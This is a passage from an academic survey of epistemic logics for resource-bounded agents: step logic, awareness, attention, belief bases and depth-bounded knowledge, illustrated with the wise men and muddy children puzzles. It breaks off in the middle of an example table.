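Konolige tested the model on a variant of the wise men puzzle, which is related to the muddy children puzzle. A king paints a white spot on the forehead of each of his three advisers, a, b and c. He tells them that every spot is black or white and that at least one is white, then asks each in turn what colour his own spot is. Neither a nor b knows, but c then answers that his spot is white.

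He reaches this answer by supposing that his spot is black. In that case b has everything he needs:

1. If a had seen two black spots, he would have concluded that his own was white.
2. He did not know, so b or c has a white spot.
3. c's spot is black, so b's is white.

Since b did not give this answer, c's spot must be white. In Konolige's variant, c instead says that he doesn't know either, but that he would if b were wiser. He thinks b cannot complete the argument. The most likely place for b to fail is the first line, because b has to reason about a's reasoning there. In the deduction model, c can represent this failure by leaving R_cba empty, or he could suppose that b cannot nest beliefs at all. Then c learns nothing from b's answer, as the possible answers show.

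| c's spot | Answer from a wise b | Answer from a less wise b |
|---|---|---|
| Black | "White" | "I don't know" |
| White | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

If c overestimates b's reasoning, he takes b's "I don't know" as proof that his own spot is white. The king has painted all the spots white, so c gives the right answer by luck, and his mistake would be revealed only if his spot were black. If c underestimates b's reasoning, he ignores good evidence and fails to learn something he could have known.

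The deduction model handles this case because b lacks a rule. It does less well with the chess players, who have the rules they need. A computer's search procedure would eventually derive whether White can force a win, so an accurate description of the players' rules would imply that they already believe the answer. The modeller has to weaken the rules artificially to represent a shortage of time. In Konolige's model, an agent either believes a conclusion from the start or can never reach it, so the model cannot represent an agent who only needs more time.

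### When silence is evidence

In the usual version of the wise men puzzle, the king asks all three men their colour at once, and after a while the wisest announces his. *Another Formalization of the Wise Man Puzzle* (1975) observes that the wisest man must make assumptions about how fast his colleagues think to justify his answer. To avoid this difficulty, John McCarthy had the men reply simultaneously.

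Elgot-Drapkin (1991), in *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem*, keeps the timing and makes it part of the solution. Step logic, which she developed with Donald Perlis, gives an agent a finite set of beliefs at each step i. If these include φ and φ → ψ, the agent adds ψ at step i + 1. The agent never reaches a final state in which it has finished thinking. It can also reason about the time, using the fact that a step has passed as a premise in the next one. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, describe this as a real-time self-reference that affects the course of the deduction.

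*A Preliminary Excursion into Step-logics* uses a version of the wise men puzzle that suits this treatment. The king seats three men one behind another and puts a card behind each. The man at the back sees the other two cards, the man in the middle sees only the front man's, and the man in front sees none. At least one card is white, and in fact all three are. After a long silence, the man in front announces that his card is white.

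The timetable below simplifies his reasoning. In it, each inference takes one step, an announcement takes one more, and the men have worked out beforehand what a silence would mean.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | If the front and middle cards were black, the back man would now know that his is white |
| 3 | The others would hear him, but they hear nothing |
| 4 | The front and middle men conclude that at least one of their cards is white |
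| 5 | If the front card were black, the middle man would now know that his is white |
| 6 | The others would hear him, but they hear nothing |
| 7 | The front man concludes that his card is white |

Suppose now that the front card is black and the middle card is white, so that the middle man will speak at step 6. If the front man expects to hear from him by step 5, he wrongly concludes from the silence at that step that his own card is white. If he expects the middle man to need until step 10, he waits longer than necessary but makes no mistake. Silence at step i is evidence against φ if the other man would have spoken by step i had φ been true. The front man therefore needs only an upper limit on the middle man's thinking time, and a generous limit delays his answer without making it false. In Konolige's puzzle, by contrast, c never reaches the answer if c underrates b.

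The front man also needs to be certain that his colleagues would reach the conclusion by then, which requires a theory of their reasoning. *Step-logics* proposes that such a theory should be analytically complete, meaning that for every step i and formula α, it proves either that the agent has determined α by step i or that he has not. Muddy children with such a theory of each other's reasoning could tell an informative silence from one in which somebody is still thinking. But the theory would have to cover everything that affects the pace of reasoning, and step logic puts no fixed limit on an agent's memory.

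### When conclusions push each other out

Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009), in *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources*, add that limit. Much earlier work used a logic to describe bounded reasoners from outside, whereas their agents reason about each other. Their paper, which appeared in Meyer and Broersen's *Knowledge Representation for Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2009), gives each agent i a knowledge base KB_i, a set of inference rules and a working memory. Three numbers bound every agent:

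- n_M is the largest number of formulas that fit in working memory;
- n_B is the greatest depth to which the agent can nest beliefs;
- n_C is the largest number of messages the agent can exchange.

Beliefs are clauses (disjunctions of atoms and negated atoms), possibly with belief operators in front. At each time step an agent performs one action:

- she reads a formula from her knowledge base into memory;
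- she resolves two clauses, for example by deriving q from ¬p and p ∨ q;
- she copies a clause c from b's memory, after which she believes that b believes c;
- she resolves two clauses that she believes b to believe, and concludes that b will believe the result at the next step;
- she adds a level of introspection to her own beliefs or to those she ascribes to b;
- she erases a formula or does nothing.

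When an agent's memory is full, a new formula overwrites an old one. Alechina and colleagues, like Duc, leave out negative introspection because an agent who records that she does not believe α may derive α a moment later.

In this model, agent a attributes a belief to agent b by predicting his next step, and she can be wrong even when she knows his premises and rules. Suppose each agent can hold three formulas in memory, and b holds ¬p, p ∨ q and p ∨ r. Agent a has copied all three. She predicts that b will derive q, but he derives r.

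| | b's memory | What a thinks it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Before | ¬p, p ∨ q, p ∨ r | ¬p, p ∨ q, p ∨ r |
| After | ¬p, p ∨ r, r | ¬p, p ∨ q, q |

b's new clause has overwritten p ∨ q, and a's new belief has overwritten her belief that he has p ∨ r. She is now right about only one of the three formulas. Waiting may not help. b could read p ∨ q from his knowledge base again and derive q later, but nothing in the model obliges him to. He may do nothing for ever, or go on filling his memory with other things. For agents with bounded memory, correct attribution therefore cannot be guaranteed even in the limit, that is, however long they continue to reason.

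Forgetting can make an agent's conclusions much harder for others to predict. Jago's *Rule-based and Resource-bounded* studies agents who reason as many AI programs do, by matching their beliefs against rules of the form "if λ₁, …, λₖ, then λ" and adding the result, one inference at a time. When several rules match, the agent may apply any of them, so agent a can't tell what agent b will believe at the next step. But if b never discards a belief, a rule that matches now will still match later. As long as b continues until no rule adds anything new, b ends with the same beliefs whatever the order, and agent a can predict them from b's facts and rules. If new conclusions push out old ones, the order can affect b's final beliefs as well as how soon b reaches them.

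### Knowing the other's strategy

Alechina and colleagues propose adding reasoning strategies to the logic. A strategy can be a set of preferences among formulas, which determине what an agent derives next and what he gives up to make room for it. If agent a knows agent b's strategy, the beliefs she attributes to him are correct in the limit.

In the example, suppose b ranks the formulas r, ¬p, p ∨ r, q, p ∨ q, from best to worst. He always derives the best new formula he can, overwrites the worst one he has, and never replaces a better formula with a worse one. He can derive q or r, so he derives r and overwrites p ∨ q. If a knows the ranking, she predicts this and concludes that he now has ¬p, p ∨ r and r. He has no reason to change anything after that, so she remains right.

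A guarantee that holds only in the limit allows mistakes before then. Agent a may need several steps to copy the contents of b's memory, and b can change them in the meantime. Her own memory is also limited. In the example, she uses all three of her memory places to track his three formulas, which leaves no room for beliefs about the world. If she tracks only some of them, she may miss the premise of his next inference.

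Solaki's logic needs a fixed order of inference to predict what an agent will conclude, and strategies supply that order. This requirement is reasonable for programs, because a designer can choose the order and give it to the other programs. People don't know their own order of inference in any detail, let alone someone else's, so a guarantee that depends on it is little evidence of how accurately they attribute beliefs.

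### Correcting a wrong attribution

An agent without such knowledge could start by assuming that the other agent is a perfect reasoner, then revise that assumption when his reasoning falls short. Philosophers who explain belief by its use in prediction often recommend this, including Daniel Dennett with his "intentional stance". Jago (2006), in *Belief and bounded rationality*, argues that it is hard to weaken the assumption of perfect rationality and that several proposals for doing so fail.

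Suppose agent a believes that agent b has worked out q, which follows from p and p → q, and s, which follows from q and q → s. If b then says that he has no opinion about q, a must stop attributing q to him. Whether she should also stop attributing s to him depends on whether he could have reached it by another route. She also has to decide whether he lacks modus ponens, in which case dozens of her other attributions are wrong too, or just has not made this inference yet. A perfect reasoner's beliefs include no record of how he reached them, so they don't help her decide. Jago's account therefore does not start from perfect rationality.

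In *Reasoning about Incomplete Agents*, Chalupsky and Shapiro (1996) address this problem for Cassie, a program they want to be able to talk with people. Their logic is nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can make Cassie give up a conclusion. Cassie can therefore be wrong about what a person has inferred and later revise that belief. This is a more realistic aim than guaranteed accuracy, though Cassie still depends on people to reveal its mistakes through what they say or do.

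### What DEL has taken up

DEL now has versions of some of these ideas, mainly in Solaki's work. An early system of hers, in *Rule-based Reasoners in Epistemic Logic*, links worlds by transitions that correspond to rules, much as Jago links an agent's states. The more recent system with attributions still has gaps.

| What a must know about b | Counterpart in Solaki's logic of attribution | What is missing |
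|---|---|---|
| His rules | The rules available to him, which can vary from world to world | A way for a to attribute a rule that she lacks herself |
| His speed | The time that each inference uses up | A clock that runs for everybody, and an event in which b is silent until a given moment |
| His memory | An amount that each inference reduces | Limited storage in which new conclusions overwrite old ones |
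| His strategy | None, since the modeller names each rule in turn | A rule for what he infers next |

With a clock in the muddy children puzzle, silence would mean "nobody has worked it out by now" instead of "nobody knows". This announcement would delete only the worlds where somebody would have worked it out by then. If agent b's reasoning speed could also vary from world to world, agent a would not have to assume that b is quick or that b is slow.

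Suppose a sees mud on b and none on c. She considers four cases, since she may be muddy or clean and b may be quick or slow. If she is clean and b is quick, he steps forward at the first request. In the other three cases he stays where he is. When he doesn't step forward, she can therefore rule out only one case, and she remains unsure whether she is muddy. In standard DEL every child is quick, so she would be certain that she is muddy.

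Her uncertainty need not be even. If she began by giving herself a probability of 1/2 of being muddy and b, independently, a probability of 1/10 of being slow, the probability that she is muddy after his silence is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 10/11.

She then has good reason to think she is muddy, and also some reason to wait for the second request, since a slow b may step forward then.

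## How do awareness, attention and stored beliefs limit what agents attribute to each other?

Child a doubts how fast b reasons from premises he already has. A person can also miss a conclusion because the question never occurred to him or because his attention was elsewhere. Several logics represent such gaps by keeping the standard clause for implicit belief and adding a narrower notion of explicit belief. What a can explicitly believe about b's explicit beliefs then depends on her limits as well as his.

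### Noticing, dropping and inferring

Fagin and Halpern's awareness filter, which lets through only the implicit knowledge in an agent's awareness set, shows how the two sets of limits combine. If E_a φ means "a explicitly knows φ", E_a E_b φ amounts to three conditions:

- φ is true at every world that an a-arrow followed by a b-arrow leads to;
- φ is in b's awareness set at every world a considers possible;
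- the formula E_b φ is in a's own awareness set.

Agent a may be unsure whether b is aware of φ, as Alice was about Eve. Or she may have all the information she needs about b but never have considered what he knows.

Johan van Benthem and Fernando Velázquez-Quesada proposed in 2010 to let events change these sets. An agent can start to consider a formula, which adds it to her set, or drop a formula, which removes it. An inference also adds a formula, but only if she explicitly knows the premises. Child b at 010, whose set contains only his three premises, can come to know m_b explicitly by two inferences. But if his father asks "Are you muddy?", the question puts m_b into his set directly. Since b already knew m_b implicitly, he now knows it explicitly without any reasoning, and the filter gives the same result as if he had inferred it.

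Often nobody else notices when an agent's awareness changes. Van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2013), in *Knowledge, awareness, and bisimulation*, use action models that change knowledge and awareness together, and show that these models can produce any conceivable change in either. For example, b can become aware of m_b in one event while a's arrow from that event leads to another, in which he becomes aware of nothing new. Afterwards she is wrong about what he explicitly knows. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also study "speculative" knowledge. An agent speculatively knows whatever stays true in all the worlds she considers possible, however the atoms she is unaware of are reinterpreted. If she has never thought of q, she speculatively knows q ∨ ¬q but does not explicitly know it. Without action models, a language with implicit knowledge can express more than a language with only explicit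 or only speculative knowledge. With action models, all three languages can express the same things.

### When b knows of something that a has never thought of

Kubono, Racharak and Tojo (2023), in *Logic of Awareness in Agent's Reasoning*, give an example where the filter lets an agent know too much about someone else. Two people, a and b, each own a convenience store and are deciding whether to open another. The atom e_a means that a will expand, e_b means that b will expand, and n means that a new supply route halves the price of goods. Owner b is aware of all three atoms, but a has never thought of n. By assumption, each owner can tell whether the other will expand exactly when the route exists. The route does exist, and both will expand.

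In the standard awareness logic, E_a E_b e_a is true because at the actual world a considers only that world possible, b knows e_a there, and a is aware of every atom in the formula. But a is unaware that a new route exists, so she has no reason to think that b could have found out her plans.

Kubono and colleagues trace the mistake to which worlds an agent can tell apart. Someone without the concept of the route cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only in n, so their logic links such worlds for her. The logic also gives each knowledge operator a viewpoint, as in "b explicitly knows φ, from a's viewpoint". Agent a cannot take b to be aware of an atom that she is unaware of herself, so from her viewpoint the same worlds are linked for b. These links lead from the actual world to one without the route, where b cannot tell whether a will expand. E_a E_b e_a is therefore false from a's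 viewpoint, as it should be.

From the same viewpoint, "a knows that b does not know e_a" is true, even though b does know e_a, as the formula for b's own viewpoint shows. We would ordinarily say that a has a false belief about b, so calling this knowledge is misleading.

The restriction on viewpoints also means that *a* cannot credit *b* with any concept that *a* herself lacks. She can't even suspect that her rival has thought of something she has overlooked, though a shopkeeper could reasonably suspect this. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, by Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, adds quantifiers over propositions to awareness logic, so an agent can know that she is unaware of something without being able to name it.

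### When awareness of the answer is not enough

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (Kubono and Tojo, December 2025) uses the links between worlds to redefine explicit knowledge. In its example, two students, a and b, have to answer the question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" Let t be the statement that angle x is 30 degrees. Both students have learned the theorems they need, but b does not think of the one about exterior angles, so he never considers the intermediate result s, that two other angles add up to 60 degrees. He is aware of t because the question mentions it, and he implicitly knows t because it follows from theorems he has learned. By the standard definition, he therefore explicitly knows t, although he has no way to derive it.

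The new definition says that two worlds look alike to agent i, written w ≈_i v, if i is aware of the same atoms at both and each of these atoms has the same truth value at both. The usual relation w ∼_i v means that i's information does not distinguish them. Agent i explicitly knows φ at w if and only if

- i is aware of every atom in φ, and
- φ is true at every world that some chain of ≈_i and ∼_i steps connects to w.

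The model for the students has three worlds. At the actual world w, s and t are true. At v, t is true and s is false, and at u, t is false. Both students have information that distinguishes w from the other two worlds, but not v from u. Since b is unaware of s, w and v look alike to him. A chain therefore leads him from w through v to u, where t is false, so he does not explicitly know t. Student a is aware of s, so no chain leads her away from w, and she knows the answer. Explicit knowledge still implies implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together no longer imply explicit knowledge.

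In this model, a also explicitly knows that b does not know t, because this is true at w, the only world she reaches. She should not know this, since she cannot see what he is thinking of. Kubono and Tojo point out that one could add worlds where a student's awareness differs, but omit them for simplicity. Suppose we add a twin of w where b does think of s and so knows t. Now a is unsure whether he knows t, as she should be. But the twin agrees with w on every atom and on what a is aware of, so by definition the two worlds look alike to her whatever information she has. Even if her implicit knowledge rules the twin out, she cannot explicitly know that b has overlooked something. The definition compares worlds only by the facts and the agent's own awareness, so it suits a logic for one agent better than one for two.

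Kubono and Tojo also introduce simple operators for becoming aware and unaware of atoms. If b becomes aware of s in the three-world model, he can tell w and v apart and at once explicitly knows t. The change takes place at every world, so a immediately knows that b knows t. As with the father's question, the agent reaches the conclusion without further reasoning once he is aware of the right atoms. Kubono and Tojo say that their notion of awareness is not meant for cases like that of a chess player who overlooks a checkmate because there are too many moves to search.

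They also concede that the logic "scarcely addresses" the worry that standard agents are too good at introspection. If b explicitly knows φ, he explicitly knows that he knows it, and so on to any depth. If he does not know φ but is aware of it, he explicitly knows that he doesn't know it. Since these principles are valid, every agent who is aware of the atoms in φ explicitly knows that they hold for b.

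### Seeing a signal and working out what it means

The filter leaves out the difference between facts a person has learned at some time and those she is thinking of now. Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini (2016), in *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents*, base a logic on it, following psychological theories of memory. Long-term memory contains an agent's background knowledge, K_i, which obeys the usual S5 axioms. Working memory contains her explicit beliefs, B_i, which need not be closed under implication. Four mental operations change the explicit beliefs:

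- +φ adds φ by perception;
- −φ removes φ by forgetting;
- ⊢(φ, ψ) adds ψ by inference if the agent explicitly believes φ and has background knowledge that φ implies ψ;
- ∩(φ, ψ) adds φ ∧ ψ if she explicitly believes both parts.

In their example, two robots, Anne and Bob, look after a person who signals with a coloured light. Red (r) means that she needs help (h), and green (g) means that she is resting and does not want to be disturbed (d). Anne knows what both colours mean, but Bob knows only what red means. It is common background knowledge that both robots know the meaning of red.

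After the light turns red (+r), both robots explicitly believe r, but neither believes h. The inference ⊢(r, h) leads both to believe h, though neither yet believes that the other does. To believe that Anne believes h, Bob needs a further inference, ⊢(r, B_Anne h), which draws on his background knowledge that if the light is red, Anne believes the person needs help. Once the robots have performed this inference and the matching one about Bob, they explicitly believe h, explicitly believe that they both believe it, and so on at every level.

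As in Solaki's logic, then, attributing a conclusion takes a step of its own. But two steps are suspiciously few for infinitely many levels of belief. They suffice because an explicit belief in this logic is a set of worlds, so formulas that are true at the same worlds, among those the agent considers possible, express the same belief. The corresponding axiom is

(B_i φ ∧ K_i(φ ↔ ψ)) → B_i ψ.

Any two things an agent knows in the background are true at all the worlds she considers possible, so she also knows that they are equivalent. By the axiom, if she explicitly believes one of them, she explicitly believes the other. Explicitly believing one thing she already knows, even a tautology she perceives, therefore brings all her background knowledge into working memory.

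The inference operation has a similar weakness. Background knowledge includes every valid implication, so a single use of ⊢ takes an agent from a premise to its most remote consequence. The number of operations therefore doesn't measure effort in this logic, whereas Solaki's logic measures it by adding up the resources each step uses.

The green light gives a better result. Anne infers d, but Bob cannot because he does not know what green means. With one more inference, ⊢(g, ¬B_Bob d), Anne explicitly believes that Bob does not believe d. But all agents perform each operation together and in public, so Bob draws the same conclusion about himself. Balbiani and colleagues leave to later work both private operations and an operation that moves beliefs from working memory into long-term memory.

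### Stored beliefs about stored beliefs

In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, Lorini (2018) builds a logic from stored sentences. He objects that standard models do not explain where an agent's possible worlds come from. In his logic, a state consists of the facts and a belief base, or set of formulas, for each agent. An agent explicitly believes exactly the formulas in her base. The bases determine the arrows between states: agent i considers a state possible if every formula in i's base is true there and the state fits the agents' common ground, the information they commonly believe. As usual, she implicitly believes what is true in all the states she considers possible.

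The formulas in a base can be about other agents' bases. Suppose a has stored p and E_b p, b has stored only p, and the common ground contains p → q. Both agents then implicitly believe q, and a implicitly believes that b implicitly believes it. But a considers some states possible where b has stored q and others where he has not, so she has no belief, explicit or implicit, about whether he has drawn the conclusion. Standard DEL rules out this doubt, but belief bases allow it without impossible worlds. If b then says that he has not thought about q, a can add ¬E_b q to her base. She then no longer considers the states where he has stored q possible, and the modeller does not have to redraw any arrows. Lorini recommends explicit belief bases to designers of robots and conversational programs, who can specify what a program stores more easily than which worlds it considers possible.

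The logic in effect gives agent a two estimates of agent b's beliefs. Her estimate of his implicit beliefs includes everything that follows from what she thinks he has stored, which is the mistake of Konolige's chess player. Her estimate of his explicit beliefs includes only what she has evidence that he stored, which is closer to the manager's assumption that her colleague never combines two remarks. A real colleague's beliefs usually lie between the two estimates, but the logic has no inference rules or measures of effort to determine where. Agent a also can't store the belief that b could work out q, because the formulas in a belief base can mention explicit beliefs but not implicit ones.

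Introspection is much weaker in Lorini's logic than in the awareness logics. If agent a has stored p, then p is true in every state she considers possible, but it need not be in her base in those states. She therefore does not even implicitly believe that she believes p, unless she has also stored that she believes it. Lorini's agents know too little about their own minds, since people can usually say whether they believe something they have just been thinking about. Kubono and Tojo's agents have the opposite problem and know too much.

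### Missing part of an event

Attention affects an earlier stage, when information first reaches an agent. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, participants watched a video of people playing basketball and counted the passes between players in white. About half failed to see a person in a gorilla costume walk through the middle of the game. People who miss such an event are often surprised to learn of it, and many believe that what they did not notice did not happen.

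An earlier version of DEL had agents who paid attention to everything or to nothing. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, let them attend to some atoms and not others. Suppose a video reveals p (the players pass the ball 15 times) and g (a gorilla crosses the scene). The action model contains events that reveal both facts, only one of them, or neither. Two principles determine the arrows:

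- Attentiveness: if an agent pays attention to whether p, every event she considers possible reveals the truth about p and is one where she pays attention to it.
- Inertia: if she does not pay attention to whether p, no event she considers possible reveals anything about p.

Ann and Bob watch the video. Ann counts the passes and believes she is paying attention to everything. Bob has seen the video before, though Ann doesn't know this, and he expects her to miss the gorilla. By inertia, the only events Ann considers possible are ones that reveal the 15 passes and nothing about a gorilla. Nobody could learn about a gorilla from such an event, so she also wrongly believes that Bob has no information about one.

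So far Ann has no opinion about g, whereas many people in her position would be sure that there was no gorilla. Belardinelli and Bolander therefore replace inertia with default values for whatever an agent does not attend to. If Ann's default for g is "no gorilla", she considers an event possible only if it has no gorilla. The table below assumes that Bob has the same default, though he does not need it because he is paying attention.

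| | Inertia | Default "no gorilla" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's belief about the gorilla | No opinion | There was none |
| Ann's belief about Bob's belief | He has no opinion | He believes there was none |
| Bob's belief about the gorilla | There was one | There was one |
| Bob's belief about Ann's belief | She has no opinion | She believes there was none |

The defaults fit the experiments better, but they are common knowledge, so Bob is never unsure how Ann fills the gap. Ann cannot suspect that Bob noticed something she missed, just as the shopkeeper could not suspect that her rival had thought of something new.

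Belardinelli and Bolander want robots to use such models when they work with people. In their example, a doctor treating an injured person does not notice that a fire has broken out, and believes by default that there is none. The robot correctly works out that her belief is false and should warn her. But this logic cannot describe how she revises her belief when she listens to the warning. There is no fire at any world she considers possible, so the update leaves her with no worlds at all, and she then believes every formula. Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025), in *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models*, acknowledge that their framework shares this limitation with standard DEL. They suggest ranking worlds by plausibility to overcome it, and a robot meant to correct false beliefs would need such a ranking.

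Their main extension lets agents pay attention to any formula, including those about other people's beliefs. For example, agent a may pay attention to what b says about p but ignore what c says about it, as a biased listener would. They also show how one agent can discover another's bias. Ann reviews a job applicant's CV, which reports good publications (p) and contributions to diversity (q). She pays attention to p but not to q, although she believes she has read everything. An AI agent has read the whole CV but does not know which parts Ann paid attention to. When she fills in her report, she enters the publications and leaves the diversity field blank. In the model, this reveals that she believes p and has no belief about q. She would believe q if she had paid attention to it, so the AI agent rules out the worlds where she paid attention to q.

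The blank field works like a child's silence. It is reliable evidence of inattention under a similar assumption, that anyone who attends to a fact comes to believe it, remembers it and reports it. The model guarantees the belief, but the example simply assumes the remembering and reporting. A real reviewer may have read the section and forgotten it before filling in the form. The AI agent would then conclude that she had never paid attention to it, and might accuse her of a bias she does not have.

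These models also set no limit on how much an agent can attend to at once. Belardinelli and colleagues plan to add one, which would require an order of priority to determine what she takes in when an event reveals more than she can handle. Attention limits only the premises she reasons from, so an agent who attends to p and to p → q believes q immediately.

### Does it matter that implicit belief is omniscient?

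All these logics except the attention models, which have only one kind of belief, include implicit belief or knowledge that is closed under logical consequence. Critics can object that they therefore still contain a perfect reasoner at the implicit level. The defence that epistemic logic describes an agent's information, not her state of mind, applies here too. Kubono and Tojo read implicit knowledge as the ideal knowledge of a logically omniscient agent, and Balbiani and colleagues assume that an agent's background information forms a deductively closed knowledge base.

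This defence works only if implicit belief does not determine what the agent explicitly believes. In Lorini's logic it does not, because an explicit belief is a stored formula. In Balbiani and colleagues' logic, though, each inference draws on a long-term memory that contains every valid implication. This does not seem to describe human memory, since people cannot remember theorems that nobody has proved yet. In Kubono and Tojo's logic, if φ logically implies ψ, an agent who explicitly knows φ and is aware of the atoms in ψ also explicitly knows ψ, however long the proof. If agent a explicitly knows that agent b meets these conditions, she explicitly knows that he knows ψ.

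The muddy children are aware of all the relevant atoms, so this last logic gives the same predictions as standard DEL. Child a therefore still misreads a slow b. With belief bases she avoids that mistake, because she considers it possible that b has stored his three premises without storing m_b, so his standing still does not show that he saw mud on her. But since the logic never requires b to store m_b, she would learn nothing from his standing still even if he were a quick reasoner or stood there for an hour.

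## How can a logic limit reasoning about beliefs about beliefs?

A person can also fail to know something because it contains too many layers of belief. "Ann knows that Bob doesn't know that Carl knows that Ann knows about the party" is much harder to follow than "Ann knows that Bob knows about the party." Most of the logics described so far let agents nest beliefs without limit. Solaki's agents use up resources for each further level, and Alechina and colleagues give all their agents the same maximum. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) lets the maximum differ between agents and between worlds, so agents can be unsure about each other's limits.

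The limit applies to modal depth, the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another in a formula. An atom p has depth 0, K_b p and K_b p ∧ K_c p both have depth 1, and K_b K_c p has depth 2.

### A depth for every agent

The models are those of standard epistemic logic with one addition, a whole number d(a, w) for each agent a and world w, which is a's depth at w. Writing d(φ) for the modal depth of φ, the clause for knowledge becomes:

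M, w ⊨ K_a φ if and only if d(a, w) ≥ d(φ) and M, v ⊨ φ for every v with w R_a v.

An agent of depth 0 can know facts but nothing about anybody's knowledge. At depth 1 she can know that b knows p, and at depth 2 that b knows that c knows p. Knowing that she herself knows p also takes depth 1, although it doesn't require her to take another agent's perspective.

An agent can now fail to know φ because she lacks information or because φ is too deep for her. Logicians usually read ¬K_a ¬φ as "a considers φ possible", but this reading is no longer reliable. If a has depth 0, ¬K_a ¬φ is true for every φ that mentions knowledge, including the contradiction "b knows p and b does not know p".

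The language also has depth atoms. P_a^n means that a has depth at least n, and E_a^n means that a has depth exactly n. These atoms have modal depth 0, so even an agent of depth 0 can know that b has depth 7, though she can't know anything about what b knows.

With depth atoms, Arthaud and Rinard can state exactly how the axioms of S5 change.

| Principle | Standard version | Depth-bounded version |
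|---|---|---|
| Distribution | (K_a φ ∧ K_a(φ → ψ)) → K_a ψ | Unchanged |
| Necessitation | From φ, infer K_a φ | From φ, infer P_a^{d(φ)} → K_a φ |
| Positive introspection | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | (K_a φ ∧ P_a^{d(φ)+1}) → K_a(P_a^{d(φ)} → K_a φ) |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | (¬K_a φ ∧ P_a^{d(φ)+1}) → K_a ¬K_a φ |

Distribution needs no extra condition because an agent with enough depth to know φ → ψ also has enough to know ψ. Introspection adds a level of nesting, so it requires one more unit of depth than knowing φ.

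Positive introspection has a second condition, inside the outer K_a, because an agent may not know her own depth. Suppose a has depth 2 and knows that b knows p, but considers a world possible where her own depth is 0. In that world she does not know that b knows p, since "b knows p" is too deep for her there. So in the actual world she knows only that if she has depth at least 1, she knows that b knows p. This doubt is strange, because she could settle it by noticing what she already knows. Arthaud and Rinard allow for such agents but also study models where every agent knows her own depth.

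Doubts about another agent's depth are more natural. Suppose c knows p at two worlds, w and v, which agree on all the ordinary facts. Agent b can tell the worlds apart, and has depth 1 at w and depth 0 at v. He therefore knows at w, but not at v, that c knows p. Agent a has depth 2 and cannot tell w from v. She knows that if b has depth at least 1, he knows that c knows p (P_b^1 → K_b K_c p), but she does not know whether b knows that c knows p. In standard DEL she could have this doubt only if she were unsure what information b had. Here she knows exactly what information he has, but is unsure whether he can use it.

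### An announcement uses up depth

Announcements are harder to adapt. The difficulty lies in the standard equivalence for what an agent knows after one:

[ψ]K_a φ ↔ (ψ → K_a[ψ]φ).

Arthaud and Rinard define the modal depth of [ψ]φ as d(ψ) + d(φ). The right-hand side therefore requires agent a to have depth d(ψ) + d(φ) before the announcement, while knowing φ afterwards requires only depth d(φ). To keep the two sides equivalent, they have each announcement of ψ reduce a hearer's depth by d(ψ).

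Some agents will be too shallow to take in ψ. If the update simply deleted the worlds where ψ is false, as a standard public announcement does, these agents would learn from it anyway. The main logic, called DPAL, therefore keeps a record of how things would be if nobody had said anything:

- every world w has an unheard copy (0, w), and if ψ is true at w, it also has a heard copy (1, w);
- among the unheard copies, and among the heard copies, agents can tell apart the same worlds as before;
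- an agent whose depth at w is less than d(ψ) cannot tell (1, w) from (0, w);
- the update adds whatever further links are needed to keep each agent's relation an equivalence relation;
- in heard copies, agents who are deep enough for ψ lose d(ψ) of their depth, while the others keep theirs, and in unheard copies nobody's depth changes.

[ψ]φ is true at w if ψ is false at w or φ is true at the heard copy (1, w).

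If agents know their own depths, those who are deep enough for ψ obey the standard equivalence above. Agents who are too shallow know the same as before about the facts and about their own knowledge, but what they know about others can change. As Arthaud and Rinard note, an agent who is unsure what another agent has taken in can no longer be certain of what that agent does not know. Suppose a has depth 1 and knows that b does not know p. Someone then announces "c knows that c knows p", which has depth 2. Agent a cannot follow this, but for all she knows b can, and he would learn p from it, so she can no longer be certain that he does not know p.

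An agent who is unsure of her own depth may gain nothing from an announcement, even if she is deep enough to follow it. Suppose ψ is true at w and v, which a cannot tell apart, and a is deep enough for ψ at w but not at v. She cannot tell (1, w) from (1, v), (1, v) from (0, v), or (0, v) from (0, w). This chain links (1, w), the copy of w where she has heard ψ, to (0, w), the copy where she has not, so at w she does not know whether she has taken anything in. To benefit from ψ, she must be deep enough for it at every world she considers possible where ψ is true.

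How a speaker divides up information also matters. In standard DEL, one announcement can always replace two in a row. In DPAL, an agent of depth 1 takes in the first of two depth-1 announcements and misses the second, but she misses a single depth-2 announcement completely. This seems realistic, since people often follow two short remarks better than one complicated sentence.

The budget is less realistic, because agents never get their depth back. Suppose a has depth 1 and knows that b knows p, and then someone announces that b knows p. Taking this in lowers her depth to 0, so she no longer knows that b knows p, even though she has just been told so. A budget could represent tiredness or a crowded memory, from which people recover, but it is a poor model of a stable limit on how many levels someone can think through.

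### Amnesia and knowledge leakage

Arthaud and Rinard also ask whether an update more like a standard public announcement would obey a rule closer to the standard equivalence. They try two such updates, neither of which adds worlds, and each has a defect that shows what the copies are for.

The "eager" update deletes the worlds where ψ is false and subtracts d(ψ) from every agent's depth, even if the result is negative. An agent of negative depth knows nothing, not even a trivial truth such as p ∨ ¬p, because every formula has depth 0 or more. Arthaud and Rinard call this amnesia. An agent of depth 0 who can see that it is raining stops knowing it when a bystander says "Bob knows it's Tuesday". The amnesia also affects deeper agents, because they can no longer learn anything from what shallow agents know.

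The "asymmetric" update avoids this by leaving shallow agents unchanged. It keeps all the worlds. If agent a is deep enough for ψ at world w, the update removes her arrows from w to worlds that differ from w on whether ψ is true, and lowers her depth. Otherwise, her arrows from w and her depth at w do not change.

Arthaud and Rinard use a model with three worlds to show what goes wrong. Agents a and c can tell all the worlds apart, but at the actual world w, b considers all three possible. Agent a has depth 1 at every world, and c has depth 2.

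| World | Is p true? | b's depth | Is "c knows that c knows p" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| w (actual) | Yes | 2 | Yes |
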